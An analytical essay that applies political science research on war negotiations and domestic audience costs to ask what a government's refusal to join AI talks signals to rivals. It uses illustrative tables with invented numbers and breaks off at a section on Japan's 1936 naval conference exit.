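A government that expects its rival to stall has good reason to refuse talks, even if it isn't worried about looking weak. Margaret Thatcher told the BBC during the Falklands War that Argentina would drag negotiations out until Britain could no longer easily use force. Ukraine turned down a Russian call for talks and a ceasefire in October 2022 because it feared Russia wanted time to conscript and resupply, which Russian sources later confirmed, according to Min. These refusals tell us more about how Britain and Ukraine saw their enemies than about how strong they were themselves.

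Governments stall in peacetime too. In the 1970s, several European members of NATO wanted to cut their armies, and the United States worried that it would have to make up the difference. It proposed that NATO negotiate mutual reductions with the Soviet bloc instead. Min writes that both superpowers meant these talks to languish, and that the European members largely kept up their military spending while the talks continued.

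### Why should talking look weak at all?

Mastro first set out the argument about adverse inference in a 2019 book, *The Costs of Conversation*. Five scholars reviewed it in *Roundtable XII-6* (Goldstein, Fearon and colleagues, 2021), and one of them, Ramsay, asks why any state would start a war by refusing to talk. A rival can infer weakness from a state's later decision to talk only if it already expects strong states to refuse. If every state were always willing to talk, a rival could infer nothing from that willingness.

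Mastro suggests three possible sources for the belief that talking looks weak. People may naturally treat communication as a reward, and so associate silence with dominance. States may have created the association themselves, in which case they could also undo it. Or it may be left over from the long period when states mostly talked to an enemy to arrange their own surrender. Mastro recommends that the United States announce a standing policy of talking to any adversary from the first day of a war, but admits that China might read this as reluctance to accept the losses involved in defending American allies. Ramsay notes that Nehru, India's prime minister, had a policy of always being open to talks. If he had kept to it, China could not have inferred anything from an Indian offer to talk in 1962.

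Fearon, Ramsay and Trager all argue for a different explanation, that states with extreme aims see no point in talking. When China entered the Korean War in 1950, Mao wanted to drive American and UN forces off the peninsula, which left little to discuss. Trager's example is Austria-Hungary in 1914, which wanted a war with Serbia and feared that negotiations might prevent it.

Mastro replies that talks have other uses, such as finding out what the enemy wants, so if talks had no drawbacks, some of these states would try them anyway. Mastro also thinks that governments often announce extreme aims to look unhurried, and points out that they later agree to talks without getting their preconditions. Fearon suggests a division that seems sensible. Extreme aims may explain why a state refuses to talk early in a war, while fear for its reputation better explains why it still refuses after learning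 from the fighting that it can't get everything.

Fearon also doubts that escalation is the only danger. Economists call it the "ratchet effect" when agreeing to one demand shows the other side that it can ask for more. A state without an enforceable contract may refuse to make the first concession because it expects a second demand. Mastro's evidence often fits this fear as well as it fits fear of escalation.

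Hall objects that Mastro neglects the benefits of talking, since a sufficiently generous offer ought to persuade a state to talk even if doing so makes it look weak. Mastro agrees in principle but found no case in the archives where the expected terms decided whether a state would talk. However, the archives cover only a few wars in Asia during the Cold War, and as Fearon says, four case studies can't establish a general pattern.

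### From war to AI talks

Mastro and Siegel's models are about war, and neither they nor Min apply their findings to AI. The mapping below is therefore an extrapolation.

| In the resilience model | In war | In AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | More troops or bombing | Faster AI development or tighter export controls |
| Cost of escalating (ν) | Casualties, money, counter-escalation | Money, lost chip sales, retaliation, less time for safety testing |
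| Resilience | Allies, industry, trained forces | Domestic chips and competitive domestic models |
| Signal of resilience | An offensive such as Tet | A strong model trained on domestic chips |

A government that relies on imported chips might want to slow the race. But if it asks for talks, its rival may conclude that it is struggling and that tighter export controls would now do real damage. It may therefore refuse talks it wants, at least until it can make its own chips. A government in the lead can have the same worry. If it proposes limits, its rival may speed up, thinking that the lead is about to disappear.

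If a government avoids talks because it fears that looking weak will invite tighter controls, it should become more willing to talk after it demonstrates a strong domestic model, or after tighter controls become too expensive for its rival. It should also be more willing if its rival has already imposed the strictest controls it can. A government that stays away in all these circumstances probably has another reason.

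But willingness to talk may be a less reliable sign of weakness when the subject is AI. In the model, it suggests weakness because states that find war expensive also tend to be fragile. A government might want AI talks because it is worried about accidents, which has little to do with where its chips come from. Suppose its willingness to talk lowered the rival's belief in its resilience only from 0.6 to 0.55. The rival's expected gain from escalating would be 0.09, still less than the cost of 0.10 in the earlier example, so the rival would hold back.

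The most obvious problem with the analogy is that no war is under way. In the roundtable, Mastro limits the argument to wars, excluding even crises, because talking looks like giving in when an enemy is using force. Governments at peace talk all the time, so one more meeting reveals little. Refusing one also reveals less than it would in a war, where, as Trager points out, every delay is damaging. The analogy fits better when one government is tightening export controls to extract concessions, because the other would then be negotiating under pressure.

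The other problem is that rivals discussing a shared risk aren't necessarily dividing a prize. In Mastro and Siegel's models, whatever A gains B loses, and talks break down because A keeps cutting its offer. But suppose a hotline for AI incidents is worth 0.05 to B, and looking weak lowers B's payoff by 0.02. B should accept, because A can't respond by making the hotline worth less. Negotiations over limits on the most advanced systems are much closer to the models, since the terms could decide who stays ahead. They also raise Fearon's ratchet problem, because a government that accepts one limit may invite demands for another.

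Who sends the invitation also matters. If Min is right that outside pressure gives warring states an excuse to talk, an invitation from the UN or a neutral country should give states the same excuse to talk about AI. A government that feared only looking weak could accept and say it was attending as a courtesy, so its attendance would be poor evidence that it wanted an agreement. If a government refused even this invitation, its rival would have more reason to look for another explanation.

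## Do domestic audiences make a refusal more believable?

If leaders would face punishment at home for breaking a vow not to negotiate (audience costs), a rival has some reason to believe that the refusal will last.

Fearon formalised the idea in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In his model, two states face each other in a public crisis, and at every moment each can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs audience costs, which grow as the confrontation goes on. The leader also loses whatever was in dispute, but that loss is the same no matter when the leader backs down.

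*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard 2011) explains that public threats have two effects in Fearon's theory. First, a leader who risks punishment at home for backing down shows the rival that the threat is probably serious. Second, the threat can change the leader's own preferences, because a leader who would have accepted a compromise may prefer to fight once backing down means disgrace. If one side comes to prefer fighting first, the other gives way. If both do before either learns how determined the other is, they go to war, possibly over something neither thought worth a war.

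### A vow not to negotiate

A vow to stay away from talks could bind a leader in the same way, but only if people at home would punish a later return. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, a government vows never to discuss limits on its AI programme, and its rival believes the vow and stops pressing for a year. That year is worth 2 to a resolute or weak state and 1 to an indifferent one. The weak state expects to catch up by the end of the year, when returning to talks would be worth 4 to it. The other two never want to return.

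| | No vow | Vow, no penalty for returning | Vow, penalty of 1 | Vow, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Weak | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the penalty is 0 or 1, the weak state makes the vow and later breaks it. If the penalty is 3, the weak state does better not to make the vow, so the rival can conclude that a state that makes it isn't planning to come back. Audience costs can therefore help a rival tell a lasting refusal from one meant to buy time, but not determination from lack of interest, because an indifferent state isn't planning to come back either.

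### How Americans judge a broken promise

Audience costs are hard to measure from history because leaders who expect a heavy penalty try not to incur it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from survey experiments. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, asked Americans to judge a president's handling of an invented crisis in which one country invades another. Some read that the president stayed out, and others read that the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing. Approval was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat.

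A vow not to negotiate differs from a threat because it is a promise to refrain from something. In 1861 Abraham Lincoln promised not to invade the southern states, and within four months he approved an attack on southern forces in Virginia. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) begin with this example in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, which compares the penalties for breaking such a promise with those for backing down from a threat. They recruited 2,226 Americans online in the summer of 2014 and gave each one version of a crisis like the one Tomz used.

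| What the president said | What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops, citing new information | 51% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | 53% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | 29% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out, citing new information | 65% |

Levy and colleagues isolate the penalty for inconsistency by comparing presidents who ended up taking the same action. Staying out after a threat lowered approval by 22 points, from 51 to 29 per cent. Sending troops after promising not to lowered it by 12 points, from 53 to 41 per cent. The public punished a broken promise to stay out, but only about half as much as a broken threat.

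Levy and colleagues think people may hear a promise to stay out as applying only "at this time". If so, a leader who says "we will not talk" may be heard as refusing only for now. Participants were also more likely to assume that a president who abandoned such a promise had learned something new. The sample was younger, more male and better educated than the country, but the results were similar across subgroups.

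#### The choice of words

In 1990 President George H. W. Bush said that Iraq's aggression against Kuwait "will not stand", without saying what he would do about it. President Kennedy was more specific in 1962, when he announced that American forces would turn back any ship carrying offensive weapons to Cuba. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, expected a president to lose more public support for going back on a specific statement like Kennedy's than on a vague one like Bush's. They tested this on 10,400 Americans in late 2006.

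When the president in the scenario said the country would stay out of a conflict and did so, 40 per cent approved. When the president said the United States "will not tolerate" an invasion and then let it happen, approval was 25 per cent. It was 16 per cent when the president had said the US military would protect the smaller country and then let the invasion happen. Approval was thus 15 points lower after the vague threat and 24 points lower after the specific one than when the president had promised to stay out.

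A second experiment, on 2,500 people in October 2008, shows how hard a specific threat can make it for a leader to back down. Approval was 24 per cent for a president who made such a threat and backed down, compared with 40 per cent for a president who went to war, lost over 4,000 soldiers and failed anyway. This comparison probably exaggerates how well a vow could keep a leader out of AI talks, since a leader who returns to talks may come home with an agreement that people like.

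#### Explaining a change of mind

Leaders can also reduce the penalty by explaining themselves. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, a president who dropped a threat because of new information was more popular than one who had never made it. New information also almost eliminated the penalty for breaking a promise to stay out. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf ran a similar test for *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019), between Donald Trump's election in 2016 and his inauguration. Republicans and Democrats punished him equally for backing down from a threat, but he could reduce the damage, even among Democrats, by saying that backing down was "in America's interest". These results suggest that Trump's public rejection of AI limits while his officials were talking to China would not commit him very strongly to refusing them.

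Excuses don't always work. In Trager and Vavreck's experiment, the president said that force was not in American interests "at this time" and promised diplomatic pressure instead, but this made no difference. The excuse in the experiment by Levy and colleagues may have worked because military experts agreed with the president's change of course. A government that has refused AI talks might likewise find it easier to return after a serious accident, or at the request of its own scientists, than after simply changing its mind.

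### Who can afford to talk to an adversary

Domestic audiences may also punish a leader simply for compromising. Brutger (2020), in *The Power of Compromise*, used survey experiments on security and economic disputes to study how leaders can avoid this, and found that they did better when they proposed the compromise themselves. A government that has refused AI talks may therefore prefer to return with its own plan, even one that resembles what its rival was already offering.

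Brutger also finds that liberal audiences are more supportive of compromise, which gives Republican presidents more room to make one. Trager and Vavreck similarly find that, among independent voters, 65 per cent disapproved of a Democratic president who stayed out of a conflict, compared with 23 per cent for a Republican who did the same. The size of this gap is uncertain because only 47 independents read those versions. Still, the gap fits the old idea that only a politician with Nixon's anti-communist reputation could have gone to China. A rival might reasonably expect a Republican president's refusal to be easier to reverse than a Democrat's.

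Hostile language can cancel that advantage. *The cost of dehumanization* (Ghosn and Bayram, 2025) surveyed 1,000 Americans in late 2018 about a fictional senator who had opposed working with Iran. After a security briefing, he decided the United States had to cooperate with Iran to defeat the terrorist group Islamic State. Half the participants read that he had earlier ruled out cooperation "under any circumstances". The others read that he had called Iran's leadership an apocalyptic cult and compared any agreement with it to a deal with the devil.

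Participants rated their support for cooperation from 1 to 4. When the senator was a Republican, the average was 2.85 if he had only ruled out cooperation and 2.45 if he had used the dehumanising language. The estimated chance that a participant would strongly support cooperation fell from 20 per cent to 9 per cent. The same language from a Democrat reduced support less.

One group read the words "under any circumstances," the closest these experiments come to a public vow not to talk. That group's average was above the midpoint of the scale, so the vow evidently didn't make cooperation unacceptable. But every participant read about a senator who had changed his mind, so Ghosn and Bayram can't say how much the vow itself reduced support. They also asked about the policy, not the senator, who might have lost votes even among people who agreed with him. They do show that insults can make it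 harder to win support for a later change of course. A government that calls its rival evil may find it harder to return to AI talks than one that firmly refuses them.

### Do leaders make promises that bind them?

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945 and found hardly any. One reason is that leaders avoid committing themselves. Snyder and Borghard cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found no threat that created a commitment the leader didn't already have. Leaders usually left the time, place and form of their response open. When they had to retreat, they could say that the rival had not done quite what they had warned against, or that some smaller step, such as boycotting the Olympics, had fulfilled the threat.

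Governments can get out of a refusal to talk even more easily. They can describe the next meeting as technical, send different officials, or discuss AI during trade consultations, as China and the United States did in September 2026.

Snyder and Borghard also argue that the public cares more about what a leader does than about whether it matches what the leader said. In 1898 Britain and France both claimed Fashoda, a post on the upper Nile. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his uncompromising letters to the French, which seemed to commit him to his position. But the British public was already furious with France and his cabinet was pressing him to stand firm, so he would have been in trouble for giving way even if he had published nothing. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

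Chaudoin (2012) found something similar in an experiment on trade agreements. People who already supported or opposed free trade reacted little to news that their leader had broken an agreement. Only those with no opinion on trade minded. Many people may have no firm opinion about AI talks. That would make them more likely to object to a broken vow, but they may also be less likely to hear about it.

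Another objection is that people care about national honour whether or not their leader has promised anything. A public that detests the rival will punish a leader for attending talks even if the leader never vowed to stay away. In that case the refusal may well last, but the vow doesn't make it more likely to. The rival also learns more about the public's feelings than about the leader's resolve, and the leader might privately welcome an excuse to talk.

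#### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the theory answer that historical cases make audience costs look smaller than they are. If leaders avoid threats they might have to abandon, historians will rarely see anyone punished for abandoning one, however angry the public would have been. Snyder and Borghard accept part of this argument, but point out that a threat can't be convincing unless the leader runs some risk, and that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out their threats.

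Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher decides who backs down. Researchers have repeatedly found a penalty this way, and Tomz found one even after accounting for people's views on the policy. But participants answer just after reading about the broken promise. Snyder and Borghard doubt that real news coverage would make it so obvious, and their doubt applies more strongly to a missed meeting on AI than to a threat of war.

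Snyder and Borghard's last objection is that authoritarian governments don't understand how the public can constrain a democratic leader. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) tested whether people can recognise audience costs in another country. They asked 1,404 Americans about a foreign leader who threatened a US military base and then did nothing. Participants expected the leader's approval at home to be 28.6 points lower than if there had been no threat, and they expected about the same drop in a dictatorship as in a democracy. This only partly answers the objection, because ordinary Americans may be better than a dictator at imagining a foreign public's anger.

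The experiments and the case studies conflict less than they seem to in the debate. People seem to dislike it when they notice that a leader has broken a clear promise, and leaders seem to avoid making clear promises. A rival should therefore take a leader's explicit promise seriously, but expect to see very few.

### Audience costs in China

Fearon expected democracies to gain the most from audience costs, because voters can remove their leaders. China's leaders don't face competitive national elections, but they may still have reason to fear public anger. *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime* (Li and Chen, 2018) takes from earlier theory three conditions for audience costs to make a leader's stance believable: people must have some means of punishing their leaders, they must dislike backing down, and foreigners must be able to see both.

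Li and Chen tested the second condition by repeating Tomz's experiment with 3,261 Chinese adults in 2014. Disapproval was 12 points higher when the Chinese government made a verbal threat and backed down than when it stayed out. The increase was 5.6 points in the survey's first round and 14 in the second, so its exact size is uncertain. A third round, which brought the total to 5,375 people, used a more realistic story about a UN peacekeeping mission. People who disapproved were mainly worried about China's international reputation.

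Li and Chen have weaker evidence that the public would punish a leader. Many participants said they would complain through social media, government offices or the National People's Congress, China's legislature. The government monitors social media and fears that online anger could turn into street protests. But saying in a survey that they would complain does not show that they would do it, or that complaints would hurt a leader. The sample was also younger, more urban and better educated than China's population.

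Some foreign experts take Chinese public opinion into account. In the survey reported in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, American, British and Australian analysts were more likely than those from six Indo-Pacific countries to raise their estimates of China's resolve after learning about Chinese public opinion.

Even so, China's leaders may have ways to back down. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) asked Chinese participants in 2015 about an imaginary conflict with Japan. Their results suggest that leaders could calm the public by threatening economic sanctions instead of force, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country, stressing the economic costs of war, or accepting UN mediation. But American military threats might make the public more hostile and a retreat harder. If the same holds for AI, a UN invitation would help Chinese leaders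 return to talks without embarrassment at home, while American pressure could keep them away longer than they wanted.

### What a vague refusal commits a leader to

None of the experiments described here tested a refusal to hold AI talks. Nearly all concern threats of war, which people probably notice and care about more. The penalty for returning to AI talks after refusing them could be much smaller than the penalties the experiments found, or even zero.

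Most refusals of AI talks are vague. A government may say that the time is not right or that another forum would be better, or it may say nothing. Trager and Vavreck's participants punished presidents for not carrying out vague threats, although less than for specific ones. In China the effect may be reversed. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe 2019) reports two survey experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes. Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of "bluster", meaning vague threats that came to nothing. If people also like tough talk about AI, a Chinese leader could gain popularity by vaguely rejecting American terms and lose little by meeting the Americans a month later.

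A vague refusal therefore gives a rival little evidence of resolve. The weak state in the table above would prefer one, because it wants to return to the talks once it has caught up. A determined leader might prefer one too, since Snyder and Borghard find that leaders of all kinds like to keep their options open. A rival therefore shouldn't conclude that a state is weak because it made no vow.

A refusal would bind a leader more if the leader made it in person, named the talks and said how long it would last. A precondition lets the leader return without breaking a promise if the rival meets it. A president who publicly refuses to discuss AI until the other side accepts inspections, for example, is committed only to holding out for inspections. China's conditions in August 2026 were fairly specific, but no Chinese leader had personally promised anything, so the public had little to punish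 when the two governments met the following month.

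## How do governments and publics read a rival's refusal?

In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. President Jimmy Carter concluded that the Soviets meant to expand and that he couldn't trust them. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought they were mainly acting in self-defence and wanted nothing in the region beyond Afghanistan.

In most signalling models, two observers who start from the same beliefs learn the same thing from a costly act. President Carter and his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, both believed in their first year in office that the Soviets were opportunists at worst, yet they later disagreed about what the invasion of Afghanistan showed about Soviet intentions. Officials could disagree much more easily about why a rival skipped a meeting on AI.

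### What leaders and intelligence services look at

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Yarhi-Milo, uses more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to compare three explanations of how governments judge an adversary's long-term intentions. Its cases are the Carter administration, Ronald Reagan's second term and British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s. The first explanation is that governments watch the adversary's costly actions, such as invading a weaker state or leaving a binding international institution. The second is that they watch the size of its armed forces. The third, which Yarhi-Milo calls selective attention, is that leaders notice whatever fits their expectations or makes a vivid personal impression, while intelligence services rely on what they are best at measuring.

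The evidence fits selective attention best. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took office more suspicious of the Soviets than Carter or Vance. When Soviet and Cuban forces backed Ethiopia in a war with Somalia in early 1978, Brzezinski saw a "larger design", while Vance thought the Soviets were exploiting "targets of opportunity". Carter grew more suspicious but didn't adopt Brzezinski's view until the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. By then Carter had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna and told Congress that the two had come to know each other better "as leaders and as men". Yarhi-Milo argues that the invasion affected Carter so strongly partly because he took it as a personal betrayal.

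American intelligence agencies also disagreed about Soviet intentions, but they all based their estimates on Soviet military strength and hardly mentioned other actions that involved sacrifice or risk. Carter, Brzezinski and Vance relied on those other actions instead. Although the Soviet military build-up was large, none of the three used it to explain what he thought the Soviets wanted.

In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Yarhi-Milo contends that leaders rely heavily on face-to-face meetings and often ignore their own experts' evaluations. If governments treat AI the same way, a refusal to talk may matter a great deal to a president and very little to the president's analysts, who would be counting chips and data centres. A refusal also deprives leaders of evidence they trust. A leader who believes he has an understanding with his counterpart might, like Carter, take a later refusal personally,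 even if a quarrel between two ministries caused it.

Yarhi-Milo studied only Western democracies, because the archives of other governments aren't open enough, so the findings are a better guide to how Washington might read Beijing's refusals than to how Beijing might read Washington's. She also didn't try to establish whether the observers were right.

### Can officials who expect hostility learn anything?

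According to Yarhi-Milo, leaders who already distrust an adversary tend to explain away its friendly acts, for example as tricks or attempts to save money.

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with ordinary Americans about the 2015 nuclear agreement, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. Costly signalling theory would predict that such a concession reassures everyone to some degree. In the experiments, the people who had needed the least reassurance were the most likely to change their minds, so the concession pushed opinions further apart.

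The gap between how officials and the public think is probably smaller than many political scientists assume. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer, 2022) compared 162 pairs of results from experiments on political elites and on the public, and found that scholars had overstated the gap. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) tested members of Israel's parliament and found that costly signals changed their estimates of a country's resolve. How credible the members found the signals depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience.

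The table below uses invented numbers to show what a suspicious official might learn from a rival's refusal to hold AI talks. In this example, a hostile rival would refuse 60 per cent of the time and a harmless one 30 per cent of the time. Each entry is the probability the official assigns to the rival being hostile.

| Official | Before | After a refusal | After an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
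| Undecided, weighs all evidence | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Suspicious, weighs all evidence | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Suspicious, dismisses good news | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Suspicious, thinks both kinds of rival equally likely to refuse | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

An undecided official learns the most from a refusal. A suspicious official who weighs all the evidence learns little, having largely expected the refusal. A suspicious official who dismisses good news can only become more suspicious. After three refusals and three acceptances, this official would put the probability of hostility at 0.99, while the one who weighs all the evidence would put it at 0.93.

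The official in the last row sees hostility in either choice. If the rival refuses talks, it wants to avoid limits, and if it attends, it is buying time. This reasoning isn't necessarily biased, because a hostile rising state does have reason to buy time, as Yoder argues. But an official who would infer hostility either way shouldn't cite the refusal as new evidence of it.

Trusting officials may have the opposite problem. If one starts at 0.30, weighing the refusal properly would raise that to 0.46 and narrow the gap with the suspicious colleague at 0.95. If the trusting official instead explains the refusal away, the gap would widen. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun tested a reassuring act, so their results don't show which would happen after a refusal.

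Suspicious governments sometimes revise their view of a rival. Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, but in 1988, after the Soviet Union had given up a great deal in a series of concessions, he said the phrase belonged to "another time, another era". Bowen examined nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States during the Cold War and concluded that American policymakers judged five correctly and four incorrectly. For example, they correctly assessed the troop cuts of 1960 and 1988, but not those of 1956. Bowen argues that they believed a signal when Soviet leaders had risked their own political position to send it, by opposing the military or other powerful groups at home.

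An American or Chinese leader who overruled the armed forces to attend AI talks would be easier to believe than one who attended with everyone's support. A refusal that pleases the armed forces and the AI companies carries little political risk for the leader, so a rival has less reason to see it as a sign of strong conviction.

### Seeing a plan behind every absence

People tend to explain their own behaviour by their circumstances and other people's behaviour by what they wanted. Governments can easily make this mistake when a rival refuses to talk. An American official may know that the United States missed an AI meeting because two departments couldn't agree on whom to send. When China misses the next one, the same official sees only the absence and may assume Beijing planned it. A Chinese official could make the same mistake about Washington.

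Discussing a rival's refusal with colleagues may not help officials interpret it more accurately. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) ran three large group experiments for *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making*, testing several biases, including intentionality bias, a readiness to assume that others acted on purpose. Groups were as biased as individuals. Whether one member was in charge or all had an equal say made no significant difference, and diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones.

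Groups may also be slower than individuals to change their minds. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and adjusted them less when new information arrived. A committee that initially takes a refusal for determination may therefore keep that view even after the other government truthfully explains that the reason was administrative.

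Observers might also judge the same refusal differently depending on which country made it. *How do Observers Assess Resolve?* (Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, 2021) found that Americans judged a country's resolve largely by its capabilities, its stakes in the dispute, its signals and its past actions. They also thought democracies were less resolved than autocracies, as did a group of elite decision-makers. If this carries over to AI talks, American observers might read a Chinese refusal as determination, while observers elsewhere might read an identical American refusal as disarray. Analysts can check for this by asking what they would have concluded if the countries had swapped places.

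### Gestures from hawks and doves

A leader's reputation can also affect how foreigners interpret what the leader does. In 2021 researchers tested this on 4,575 American adults, who read about a tense rivalry between the United States and Russia in the Arctic in 2027. Some read that the Russian president was a hawk who favoured military solutions, and others that he was a dove who favoured diplomacy. In the scenario, he then closed either one of Russia's Arctic bases or all but two. Participants said whether the United States should close some of its own.

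| Local military balance at the start | Russia's gesture | Support for closing US bases | Extra support if the Russian leader was a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States stronger | Closed one base | 37% | 16 points |
| United States stronger | Closed five of seven | 45% | 12 points |
| Russia stronger | Closed one base | 18% | Under 3 points |
| Russia stronger | Closed seven of nine | 44% | 6 points |

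After the smaller gesture, participants were 31 points more likely to believe a dove wanted peace than a hawk, whichever side was stronger. This gap barely shrank after a bigger concession, though the researchers had expected one to help hawks. When Russia was stronger and closed only one base, the extra support for a dove was not statistically significant. Most participants didn't want to weaken the American position further, whether a hawk or a dove was asking.

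A hawk's advantage at home may therefore come with a disadvantage abroad, because the rival may doubt the hawk's sincerity. If Chinese officials react like these participants, a hawkish American president who returned to AI talks after a long refusal would have to overcome more suspicion in Beijing than a dovish one. And if Chinese officials believed China was behind in AI, a small American gesture might achieve little, whether a hawk or a dove made it.

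The experiment didn't include a leader who refused anything, so it doesn't show how a rival would read a refusal. A refusal by a dove would be more surprising than one by a hawk, so a rival might learn more from it. But the rival might also trust the dove enough to accept an innocent explanation, and so read less into the refusal.

### Taking the rival's point of view

Many people think that governments would get along better if they tried to see a situation as their rivals do. According to The Journal of Politics Blog's *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, this idea influenced the foreign policy of the last two Democratic administrations in the United States.

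A security dilemma arises when each side takes steps to defend itself and doesn't realise that they look threatening to the other. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) found signs of this thinking in both China and the United States, especially among Chinese participants. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people preferred, but it often made them favour escalation over cooperation.

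People have to use what they already believe about a rival to imagine its point of view. Someone who thinks China wants to dominate AI may imagine a Chinese official planning to do so, and become more worried. Someone who thinks China fears American export controls may instead imagine an official who is reluctant to bargain under pressure.

In *Perceiving a Competitor*, Abbe (2026) argues that American security officials still need to take China's perspective, but warns that doing so can worsen a conflict. According to Abbe, American observers are prone to egocentric bias, and Chinese observers tend to see the relationship as adversarial. If China refused AI talks, an American might therefore ask why the United States would refuse them and assume that China had the same reason. A Chinese observer might start by assuming that any American refusal was hostile.

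Officials trying to understand a refusal would probably do better to list several possible motives and look for evidence that would distinguish between them. If they only imagine the rival's reasons, they can't check whether they guessed right.

### What the public wants its government to do

Once a rival has refused, the other government must decide whether to offer better terms, hold out or retaliate. Walter (2026), in *Public opinion on foreign policy responses to non-cooperation*, studied how voters think about such choices, using seven survey experiments on real disputes:

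| Dispute | Participants | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine | 2,999 Swedes, 3,001 Finns and 3,255 Hungarians | 2022–2023 |
| Turkey's block on Sweden and Finland joining NATO | Swedes and Finns | 2022 |
| Britain's request for exceptions to EU market rules | 11,543 people across the EU | December 2019 |
| Switzerland's request for exceptions to EU market rules | 10,792 people across the EU | June 2019 |

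In each experiment, some participants read about the harm that standing firm would cause, such as higher energy prices. Others read about the long-term risk of giving way, usually that it would encourage more bad behaviour. A third group read about both, and a control group read about neither.

Overall, people who read about the long-term risk were less willing to compromise than those who read about the immediate harm. Those who read about both tended to give more moderate answers, although worries about reputation usually outweighed those about the immediate harm. Participants generally leaned towards a tough response in every case except Hungarian opinion on sanctions.

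A government that wanted public support for meeting a rival's conditions would therefore do well to emphasize what the country loses without talks, such as the chance to be warned of a dangerous AI accident. Its opponents would say that making concessions to get a rival to attend teaches every other government to demand them too. Walter's results suggest that the opponents would often be more persuasive.

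But the information affected only participants who thought the other country was being uncooperative and who disliked the consequences described. Over 90 per cent of Swedes and Finns held Russia mainly or entirely responsible for the situation in Ukraine, compared with about 40 per cent of Hungarians. If European publics can disagree this much about an invasion, many people may see nothing wrong with a government declining a meeting on AI. People who think the risks of AI are exaggerated also wouldn't mind much about losing the talks.

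A refusal could look worse if the government had promised to attend. Schweinberger surveyed 4,181 people in the United States and China about accusations that the other country had broken its trade promises. Walter cites this work as evidence that voters care whether states keep their word. A government that never agreed to talks has broken no promise, so its rival would have trouble convincing people that it had.

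How a government describes the rival's return can also matter. The University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page summarises an experiment in which presenting a step back from the trade war as a win reduced the damage to the Chinese government's standing with its public. However, if the United States also claimed to have won, that could undermine the Chinese government's efforts, even if the United States was backing down. If an American president boasted of forcing China back to AI talks, Chinese leaders might similarly find it harder to stay.

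### No direct test of a refusal

None of these experiments varied whether a state turned up for talks. Participants judged a nuclear agreement, base closures, sanctions, a veto and requests for special treatment. Turkey's veto comes closest, because Turkey withheld cooperation until Sweden and Finland met its demands, much as a government does when it sets preconditions for talks. But Turkey was blocking their entry into a military alliance while Russia was at war nearby, which is far more harmful than missing a meeting that would have produced only a joint statement.

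How vivid a refusal is could affect how much anyone learns from it. President Carter reacted strongly to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan partly because it was so dramatic. An absence from a technical meeting is easy to miss, so leaders may not notice it unless the press or a suspicious adviser points it out. An adviser who does this chooses which refusals the leader hears about, and may not mention the meetings the rival attended.

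Officials who expect hostility are most likely to learn something when the rival surprises them. Suppose they expect it to reject all cooperation on AI, and it refuses talks on limits but accepts an incident hotline. They would have to explain the acceptance or ignore it. To make ignoring it less tempting, they could record beforehand how likely they think each response is and what they would conclude from each.

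An experiment could test much of this fairly cheaply. Participants in China and the United States would read that the other country had been invited to AI talks and attended, declined, set a condition or sent junior officials. The researchers would vary the subject of the talks and the reason given, and would ask beforehand how hostile participants thought the other country was. They would also need to ask separately whether the country seemed determined, weak or uninterested, because a question about hostility alone would miss those differences.

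## What did rivals conclude when states stayed out of arms control talks?

For a century, governments have had to interpret refusals to talk, and some of their private guesses are now public. Three arms control cases allow a comparison between what rivals concluded and what later came to light. Japan left a naval conference in 1936, the Soviet Union walked out of missile talks in 1983, and since 2019 China has turned down most American invitations to discuss nuclear weapons. Judgments about the Chinese case are much less certain because it is unfinished and foreigners can't see Beijing's records.

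### Japan leaves the London naval conference

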